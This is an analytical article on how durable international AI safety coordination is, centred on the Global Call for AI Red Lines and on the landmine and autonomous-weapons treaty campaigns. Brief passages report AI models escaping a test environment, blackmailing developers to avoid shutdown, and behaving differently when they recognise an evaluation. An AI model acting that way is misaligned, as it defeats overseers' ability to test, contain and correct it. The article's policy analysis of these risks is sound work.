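# Durability of international coordination initiatives on AI safety

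## What it means for an international initiative to last

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort by governments, companies, scientists and campaigners to agree on shared limits for AI, or at least to keep talking about them. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and it takes the form of open letters, summits, company pledges, meetings of experts, talks between rival governments and a few new bodies at the United Nations (UN) and elsewhere. An initiative here means any organised attempt to get states or companies to accept shared limits or regular talks, whether or not it has legal form. Some initiatives have staff, money and a fixed calendar, while others are just a web page with a list of names.

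The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began as a web page with a list of signatories. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning outright bans on certain uses or behaviours rather than rules for managing them. According to an article on the OECD's website, the campaign opened on 22 September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations supported it. In late November 2026, about five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

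Signing an open letter does not oblige anyone to convene a meeting. For a body that grows out of such a letter to exist ten years later, other people must first do a lot of more routine work.

### From a call to an institution

To become an institution, an initiative that begins with a letter needs a state sponsor, a mandate, a secretariat with a budget, a series of meetings, and eventually renewal by people who were not there at the start. Some institutions begin without a letter. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, and American officials assembled it quickly because they had a programme to run, as the political scientist Julia Gray (2026) recounts in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. Campaigners start without a programme or the money to run one.

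Signatures can show demand, and they are easier to collect when the details are left open. The organisers of the Global Call give examples of possible red lines but endorse none, and they leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them get both staff of competing AI companies and former heads of state to sign. It also postpones disagreement until governments have to agree on wording. If no government takes the matter up, the initiative ends at this stage, usually without an announcement.

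A sponsor is a government willing to host talks, circulate a draft and lobby other governments. Barbados has recently played part of this role for AI. It and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, where Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A small state can host a summit, but it has little influence over the governments in whose territory companies build the most capable systems. Without that influence, a sponsor may produce only a closing statement.

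An initiative also depends on its mandate, the formal decision that sets what a body may do and for how long. In a forum that works by consensus, a single state can block any decision. The talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human control) are an example. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. In November 2026 Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. The states present agreed only to continue the talks and "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pressed for the quick adoption of binding rules, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much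 to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

To carry out its mandate, an initiative needs a secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and follows up commitments. A secretariat needs people and a regular income, and *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) describes how a body loses both. Member states stop paying their dues and send fewer, more junior delegates, until the organisation can no longer hire anybody or hold a meeting worth attending. Location can also make hiring harder. Consultants hired by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional trade organisation, found that its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, struggled to fill senior posts as conditions in the city worsened.

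Bad timing can do the same damage faster. In 1902 nine countries founded a secretariat to standardise the names of medicines. Its work soon stopped when the First World War cut off travel and funds. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), who describes the case in *Death of international organizations*, suspects that the secretariat was too new and too poorly established to survive the war. The World Health Organization eventually took on the functions that the secretariat's founders had planned for it.

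For an initiative to last, its members have to keep meeting, so somebody has to host each meeting. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation whose history Gray traces, stopped meeting in 1994 because Libya would not take its turn as president. Algeria called a summit in 2001 to revive it, but Morocco's foreign minister stayed away and the attempt failed. The members did not meet in full again until 2012.

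Finally, an initiative has to survive the departure of its founders or the loss of the purpose they had in mind. Gray (2018) gives the example of the Mano River Union, which grew out of a friendship between the presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone and has barely operated since the 1990s. The World Bank survived the loss of its original purpose. Its founders meant it to finance post-war reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan took over most of that work, and the Bank spent the 1950s making a narrow range of loans for infrastructure and energy. George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, then turned it into a development institution with economic research at its centre. The Bank still had staff, money and regular business when he arrived. A successor has much less to work with if an initiative loses its founder before it has any of these.

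### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

The type of agreement affects how participants can leave it. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. It may also set up an organisation with its own legal standing, which continues to exist legally even if interest fades, until its members dissolve it, replace it or let its founding treaty expire. A non-binding declaration records what governments jointly believe or intend, and creates no legal duty. The Bridgetown summit produced one, a Call to Action that urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In AI, companies make most of these commitments.

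The line between voluntary and binding commitments can shift. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they gain access to markets. If governments did that, a voluntary promise would become a requirement for doing business. The shift can equally go the other way. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a binding treaty, but the accord its members now plan to work on may be voluntary.

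Many scholars expect more formal arrangements to last longer, which the record only partly supports. Their reasons are that states have already put work into negotiating a treaty organisation, officials and companies have adapted to its rules, and its staff have careers to protect.

### Four outcomes

Four outcomes describe what can become of an initiative. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's and Gray's histories supply an example of each from outside AI.

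| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidated | It has a renewed mandate, regular funding and staff, and work that continues between meetings | The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874 and still at work |
| Absorbed | It has ended, but another body carries on its work | The International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952; the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of its activities |
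| Stalled | It still meets but takes no decisions of substance | The OEEC in the later 1950s, after Marshall Plan money had wound down |
| Ended | It has stopped, and no other body carries on its work | The Warsaw Pact, which came to a complete end in 1991 |

The OEEC's later history shows that a stalled initiative may not be close to ending. Its members kept meeting while attempts to negotiate a European free trade area failed, and they used the meetings to work out something else. In 1961 they turned the OEEC into the OECD, with new work in economic statistics, country reviews and development aid. In the table's terms, the OEEC was first stalled and then absorbed.

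It is hard for a young body to qualify as "consolidated", because a body in its first term cannot have a renewed mandate, however active it is. Almost no AI initiative is old enough to have faced a second decision on whether it should exist.

### How often international organisations die

Political scientists have studied how often international organisations die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a list of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had died by 2015. The list includes only organisations that had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

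Her broad definition of death counts an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its founding treaty expired, a successor replaced it, it merged into another body, or it showed no sign of activity for more than ten years. Successors account for 61 of the deaths, formal dissolution for 58, inactivity for 48, mergers for 40 and expired treaties for only four. The 101 successions and mergers, a little under half of the 218 deaths, left another body doing at least some of the work. About one in five of all 561 organisations therefore ended without a formal successor or merger, compared with the 39 per cent that died under her definition.

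The organisations that died did so at an average age of 23, about half of them within two decades of founding. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns against reading this average as a life expectancy, because it leaves out every organisation that is still alive. Within their first decade, 47 organisations died. States had founded all 561 by 2005, so each had a full ten years in which to fail before the count in 2015, and roughly 92 per cent survived them. The true rate may be slightly lower, because some of the youngest could have become inactive too recently to be counted as dead under the ten-year rule. Even so, surviving ten years is a weak test of durability for a body that already has a treaty, an office and a budget.

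Gray's 2018 article applies a stricter test than whether an organisation still exists. She classified 70 international economic organisations, all with a secretariat and meant to promote free trade among their members, for each year from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive if it held at least one meeting that year and its members traded at least as much with one another as a standard economic model would predict from their size, distance and shared history. She called it a zombie if it kept up some activity but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive. On this measure, about 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

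Trade is a crude measure of whether a secretariat achieves anything, as Gray acknowledges. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade after its founding in 1975, then moved into security and built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping arrangement in Africa. A measure based on trade alone would miss that. Even so, a large minority of organisations with offices and letterheads probably make little progress on the task for which states created them.

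Gray wrote in 2026 that international organisations "very rarely die outright", which seems to conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure of 39 per cent. Much of the gap comes from how they count deaths. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts each organisation once, by its final fate, and treats replacement by a substantially different successor as a death, while Gray would often see the same event as adaptation. Size also matters, because states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, as Dijkstra and Debre (2022) found in *The Death of Major International Organizations*. They identified only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

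None of these rates transfers well to AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes ad hoc conferences, such as AI summits without a permanent secretariat, bodies created by existing organisations, such as UN panels and dialogues, and two-party arrangements, such as talks between Washington and Beijing. She also counts only organisations whose main members are states, which rules out company pledges. Her time limit for disuse also fits AI poorly, because an initiative that launched in 2023 and became inactive the next day would not count as dead until 2033. Gray's test needs a secretariat and a measurable output such as trade, and AI safety has no agreed measure of output.

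Estimates based on these datasets are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, because the datasets include only bodies that states had already agreed to found. They leave out calls that never found a sponsor and proposals that never received a mandate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also cites earlier research showing that offshoots of existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate than independent ones between 1981 and 1992. However, a loose series of meetings costs little, so its participants have less reason to close it down, and it may continue in a diminished state for a long time.

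### Five questions to ask of any initiative

The base rates give little guidance, so it is better to look at how each initiative works. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong, judging by the histories above.

1. Who convenes it, and who pays? An initiative that depends on a new volunteer each year can stop when nobody volunteers. One with assessed dues can still starve, but more slowly and in public.

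2. What is the mandate, and when does it expire? Treaty expiry killed almost none of the organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list because most founding treaties have no end date. The autonomous weapons talks, by contrast, have a two-year extension.

3. Do the United States, China and the leading AI companies take part? Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. An absence need not be fatal. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, one member's departure can make no difference to an organisation's lifespan, several departures raise the risk of death, and the exit of a dominant regional power can even provoke useful reform. Those were organisations that already existed, however. A power that never joins a new one is a different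 problem.

4. What work goes on between meetings? Reports, inspections, shared testing and technical standards give participants a reason to come back. CARICOM has stayed active partly because specialised agencies for health, disaster management and other fields do work that its summits do not.

5. What happened when a host or leader changed? For many AI initiatives the only honest answer is that it has not happened yet. For the Bridgetown framework the test comes almost at once: Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he proposed.

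A sixth question, whether the initiative has made AI any safer, is separate from the other five. In her 2026 paper, Gray sorts organisations into life, stagnation, change and decline according to their meetings and output, but adds that none of these categories shows whether an organisation is doing its job well. A busy organisation may produce little of value, and closing one that has finished its task is not a failure. A dormant organisation may be worth keeping because it preserves legal authority and experienced people at low cost until governments want them again.

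CARICOM shows that an organisation can survive for decades while struggling to carry out its decisions. It has existed since 1973 and regularly holds meetings and issues plans and communiqués. Its secretariat has no real power to enforce them, member states often send delegates who cannot commit their governments, and the region's leaders have long complained about how little gets carried out. Critics of the autonomous weapons talks make a similar complaint. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said after the November extension that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

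## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting in New York for the UN's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit little more than a year old, started the project and ran the campaign with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Collecting signatures took much longer than planned. In the comments on the organisers' launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one organiser recalled that some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The organiser's own, more cautious estimate was also too low, by a factor of about ten.

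The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 people and 70 organisations. CeSIA cited 90 organisations in December 2025, and the campaign's website gave the same figure the following July, so the number of organisations probably grew quickly for three months and then slowly, if at all.

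The signatories are unusually varied. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; and, from China, professors at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. But Pachocki and Clinton signed as individuals and could not commit their employers. Neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, endorsed the call at its launch, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. The heads of state on the list have all left office, so they cannot instruct a foreign ministry.

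### What the call asks for

The four-paragraph Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French version asks for an "accord politique", a political agreement, which in diplomacy usually means a non-binding declaration. Such a declaration could name the red lines but could do little to enforce them.

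The FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website describes how red lines might be enforced. A treaty would set common rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body would independently check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

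It is hard to see how states could have built all this in fifteen months, and the organisers did not plan for them to. They proposed that, by the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing governments issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. Either step would only have started a negotiation, whereas the call is for a finished agreement.

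### Examples without a fixed list

At launch, the organisers offered eight examples of possible red lines. Four would restrict uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The other four would restrict what AI systems are able to do. One of these, the "termination principle", would prohibit building a system that cannot be shut down immediately if humans lose control of it.

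Leaving parts of the call open brought in signatures. For example, the organisers wrote in the launch discussion that they chose not to centre the text on the risk of human extinction because doing so would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the loss of "meaningful human control", which early signatories had told them was a more concrete idea for policymakers.

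The list of examples is not part of the text that people signed, and the website warns that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A diplomat who takes up the call therefore knows that 300 people support the general idea, but not how many of them would back any particular ban. The list would have to become shorter in a negotiation, but it has not. By July 2026 it had ten examples, including new ones on children's safety and on AI that persuades people better than human experts can. The example on cyberattacks has become more precise and now includes systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

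Other groups use "red lines" to mean different prohibitions. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues for red lines on the basis of existing human rights law, and its examples include predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. A government worried about engineered pandemics could support "red lines" and still oppose banning most of these uses.

### What a negotiator would have to define

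Self-replication is one of the easier examples to define. The call's version would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", an idea that scientists from China and the West had endorsed in Beijing in 2024. The article on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, contrasts it with a much vaguer ban on "power-seeking" by AI. An observer can identify the steps a system takes to copy itself. Negotiators would still have to agree on a threshold, a test, an inspector and a penalty.

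The word "capable" makes the threshold hard to define. In the launch discussion, one commenter objected that some ordinary programs, such as evolutionary algorithms, already contain parts that replicate. Another cited a preprint called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. A further reply said that the preprint showed only what was possible in principle, and that current systems could not yet replicate at full scale on the internet. These positions are compatible, but a treaty would have to specify which kind of replication counts. Some systems may have crossed the line before the campaign began if a single successful copy in a laboratory is enough, but perhaps none had if a system must spread from machine to machine and survive attempts to remove it.

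The second half of the sentence, on systems that improve themselves, is worse. AI companies already use their models to help build new ones, and any limit on this will look arbitrary. CeSIA noted in its December 2025 funding bid, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, that OpenAI had set one of its internal thresholds at a fivefold acceleration of AI research, while Anthropic had set one at twofold. "Explicit human authorization" may also mean little if an employee approves each step without reading it.

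Suppose negotiators agreed to prohibit AI systems that can copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control. An evaluator could test a model by putting it in a sealed network with tools and a reason to avoid shutdown. A working copy would show that the model has this ability, but failure to produce one would not rule it out, because the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The article on the OECD's website would therefore require developers to prove that their systems stay within the line even when users try to trick them. It acknowledges that developers probably cannot prove this for many current language models. Applied strictly, such a rule would ban much of what the industry now sells, so states would have to agree on a lower standard of proof.

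Somebody would then have to run the tests, which could be the company, a government institute, a licensed private auditor or an international inspectorate. Testers outside the company would need access to the model and its training records, which companies may withhold as trade secrets and governments may withhold on national security grounds. An agreement between rivals is even harder, because each side would have to trust findings about systems it cannot examine itself.

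The last issue is the penalty for a violation. Banning release would come too late if a system had copied itself during training, so the agreement might have to require developers to stop training or cut the system's network access, and specify who may allow them to resume. The campaign's website suggests severe national penalties but does not explain what would happen if the violator were a government, or a company that its own government declined to punish.

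### The search for a sponsor

Within days of the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed the call, told the UN Security Council about it. The campaign then needed a government willing to take it up. According to CeSIA's funding bid on the grant-making site Manifund, its staff would visit diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva in January 2026 to find a "champion state", then continue their efforts at the AI summit in Delhi in February, the G7 summit in June and the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. The goal was a General Assembly resolution on red lines in September. CeSIA thought France would be the ideal champion because it held the G7 presidency for 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

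The bid also shows how little support the plan had. CeSIA asked for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of the year, and with nine days left it had raised nothing on the site. Longview Philanthropy, a grant adviser, had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but no money had arrived. Other sympathetic organisations active at the UN had told CeSIA they would not work on red lines. CeSIA warned that the call would "deprecate quickly" unless somebody acted on it soon.

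On 4 December 2025, The Future Society held the seventh Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, in London. In a closed session, 76 people from 16 countries, including some from AI companies and government safety institutes, discussed where to draw red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their suggestions under seven headings, from chemical and biological weapons to human rights, and cautions that the specific lines do not represent a full consensus.

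The participants' advice on strategy fits poorly with the campaign's deadline. They broadly agreed that working through procurement rules, financing conditions, sector regulations and model laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty, since governments would probably avoid binding limits. They saw US-China cooperation as a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control, and many warned that red lines without technical verification could be purely symbolic. The Future Society, one of the call's organisers, published this advice.

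The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty, by its own count. One workshop took place in Delhi during the summit. At launch, the campaign had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines there and turn the risk thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 into shared ones. In its account of Delhi, it mentions only the workshop. The campaign also says that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the campaign held all the workshops and had published examples in four of the six areas beforehand.

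CeSIA also worked directly with companies. In March 2026 it helped organise a London workshop where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds, according to the CV of CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026). CeSIA had named this work, which does not need a champion state, as its fallback if none appeared.

The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would involve a public consultation and produce an outcome document that defined red lines. Global Partners Digital announced that it would press the Dialogue's co-chairs to include red lines in the official results. At the end of July the campaign's website still described the Dialogue as upcoming, possibly a sign that few people were maintaining the site.

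### Türk's speech and the declarations of autumn 2026

The most senior new support came from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In *HRC63* (2026), his speech opening the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September, Türk said he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. His two examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both had precedents. In July, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company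 that hosts AI models, and several laboratories had published evaluations with blackmail-like behaviour.

Türk asked for action from a smaller and arguably more relevant group of countries than the Global Call does. He did not mention the campaign, list the red lines or set a date. He promised to write to AI companies, which his office can do without permission, but only states can submit a resolution.

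Two weeks later, on 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with the endorsement of 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

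The Finnish-Norwegian proposal is the closest that states have come to what the campaign wanted. Governments would meet when a system crosses the threshold, whereas a red line would forbid the system. The text does not ask anyone to slow or pause development, according to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report based partly on Politico's interview with the two leaders. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take the idea further.

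The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the statement at its launch, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The campaign had hoped the UN's scientific panel on AI would write a brief on verifiable red lines. According to the same article, the panel's report, published the same day as the statement, instead recommended several layers of safeguards, such as limits on the tools that AI agents can use and mechanisms to cut them off. The next day President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

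France, which CeSIA had most wanted to champion the red lines, chose a voluntary text. Under the Paris Call of 9 November, AI developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The second promise resembles the termination principle but does not ban models that cannot be interrupted. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

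### Weeks before the deadline

No state appears to have submitted a draft agreement on AI red lines by early December 2026, or a General Assembly resolution to start negotiating one. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, since they are on the campaign's list of examples and seven countries proposed negotiations on them in November. But that proposal failed, and talks on these weapons began more than a decade before the call. Guterres asked in Bridgetown for a framework "within the next year", which would mean by late 2027.

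In its funding bid, CeSIA ranked seven levels of success, which are a fair standard for judging the campaign. From lowest to highest, they are: (1) a better understanding of the problem, (2) greater awareness among policymakers, (3) an international norm that risk thresholds need coordination, (4) thresholds precise enough to use, (5) agreement among safety-minded companies on common thresholds, (6) a G7 statement or UN resolution that mentions red lines, and (7) a resolution that starts negotiations by the end of 2026. The campaign has probably reached the second level. The autumn declarations count as partial progress on the third, although other people wrote them and the campaign's influence on them is unclear. Companies have met to compare thresholds but do not seem to have adopted common ones. There is no sign of the top two levels.

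By the end of July, the organisers had not relaxed their deadline. Their website still argued that governments had to act in 2026, and pointed to the French G7 presidency, which lasts until 31 December. The last event on the calendar drawn up at the Athens Roundtable is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, hosted by the United States, whose government rejected international control of AI in September.

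### Other open letters

The Global Call is one of a series of public appeals, and three others are comparable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman and Amodei, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe, as The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter that also asked for international coordination.

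None of the three established its own staff, mandate or regular meeting. The organisations behind them already existed and went on with other work. The laboratories did not pause in 2023. The letters may have made it easier for governments to hold the AI summits that began that November, but their influence is difficult to separate from the effect of the technology itself.

The Global Call has had slightly more lasting results, mainly because its organisers kept working on it after the launch. Those results include the workshops and a subgroup on international AI red lines, which is part of a network of civil society groups and academics run by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The subgroup has spent months refining possible red lines. Its members cannot commit a government to any of them, but its host organisation will still exist in 2027.

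### Objections and replies

Critics objected almost immediately that the lines were vague. On the forum LessWrong, the user habryka complained that the central question was what the lines actually are. Segerie replied that the website gives concrete examples, and asked whether the disagreement was about their absence from the main text. He conceded that some red lines others have proposed are useless and that a few might be harmful. According to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), he argued at the launch that countries that cannot agree on what to do with AI can at least agree on what it must never do. This is plausible for a general principle, but the self-replication example suggests that much of the disagreement is about the threshold and the inspections, which a statement of principle leaves open.

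Doubts about the great powers have held up better. Semafor judged at the launch that the United States and China were unlikely to give up their race in order to adopt red lines, and nobody in either government has sponsored the call since. The organisers reply on their website that states agreed on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War. When a commenter objected that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification and that the Soviet Union violated it, an organiser accepted the point and offered to look into adding a caveat. The organisers later added more examples to the website, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, and the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and campaigners concluded without the largest military powers.

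The landmine example is the most useful to the campaign because its approach does not depend on the United States or China. But while countries that banned landmines could destroy their own stocks, most of the countries likely to join a similar coalition on AI have no frontier developers to restrain. They could put some pressure on foreign companies by refusing market access to systems that fail a test, but they could not stop anyone from building such a system abroad.

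The deadline is the easiest part of the campaign to criticise in hindsight, because it sets a date on which everyone can see that the campaign has failed. Guterres ran the same risk with autonomous weapons. He had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the November meeting missed it. The organisers justify setting a date by arguing that delay leaves less room to act, both technically and politically. They cited experts who thought AI might be able to replicate autonomously on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. The date also helped them plan and gave them an argument to put to funders, and an appeal without one might have faded sooner. CeSIA's funding bid explained what it would do if no champion state came forward or if companies refused to cooperate, but it had no plan for what to ask of governments after 31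 December.

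## The campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have tried to repeat the success of the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, one of the precedents that the Global Call's organisers cite. Human Rights Watch and several other groups worked on both the landmine and autonomous weapons campaigns, and each campaign brought its case to the CCW, which decides by consensus. The landmine campaign had a treaty five years after its founding, while the campaign against autonomous weapons still has no treaty after fourteen years, only an agreement to hold two more years of talks.

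### Leaving the CCW in 1996

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Some had seen the harm firsthand while treating the wounded or clearing minefields. They demanded a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Compliance would be easy to check, because an army with any such mines would be in breach.

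The CCW already had a protocol on mines, and its members met between September 1995 and May 1996 to revise it. Under the consensus rule, the states that wanted to keep their mines decided how far the revision could go. The new version required mines to be detectable and some to deactivate themselves. Armies could still lay mines, and states could take up to nine years to meet some of the technical standards.

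About 40 governments wanted a total ban by then, and Canada invited supporters to Ottawa in October 1996 to plan the next steps. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most delegates by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote a draft, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before finishing it in Oslo in September 1997. The rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, and decided not to sign when the other governments refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

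Canada had changed both who took part in the talks and how they made decisions. A government that opposed a ban could observe the talks but not block them. As a result, several of the countries with the largest stocks of mines stayed out.

### What kept the treaty going

The treaty took effect in March 1999. It gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land. Many members cannot clear their land in time and have to present a plan and ask the others for an extension, so the members have something to decide when they meet each year. Since 2001 a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has helped them prepare for the meetings and write their reports. The unit depends on voluntary contributions, so its income is not fully secure.

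The treaty has no inspectorate, so members report on their own compliance and campaigners check the reports. In 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began publishing the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey of mine use, production, clearance and casualties that also covers countries outside the treaty. The survey gave the campaign permanent work after it had won the ban, which the signatories of an open letter rarely have.

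The treaty is consolidated by the standards used here, and under it members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Some of them still changed their behaviour, and the open trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

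No state had withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the three Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that they might need mines to slow an invasion by Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no procedure for suspension, and a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

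About 160 states remain in the treaty, and the meetings and the *Monitor* continue, so it is unlikely to collapse soon. But the withdrawals show that going ahead without the great powers can weaken a treaty years later. Russia's absence mattered little to its neighbours while they thought war unlikely, but it became their main reason to leave once they feared an attack.

### How autonomous weapons reached the CCW

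An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already apply to all autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether these weapons need rules of their own.

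In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Within a year the discussion had moved from the UN's human rights bodies to its arms control bodies, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in an interview. The founding organisations of the campaign Stop Killer Robots first joined forces in 2012 (Stop Killer Robots, 2024), and the campaign went public in April 2013. It now has more than 300 member organisations and an independent secretariat in Geneva.

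CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then decided to create a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to all CCW members, and its delegates speak for their governments. At the 2021 Review Conference, which is held every five years, states gave the group one more year to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" is deliberately vague and covers anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines.

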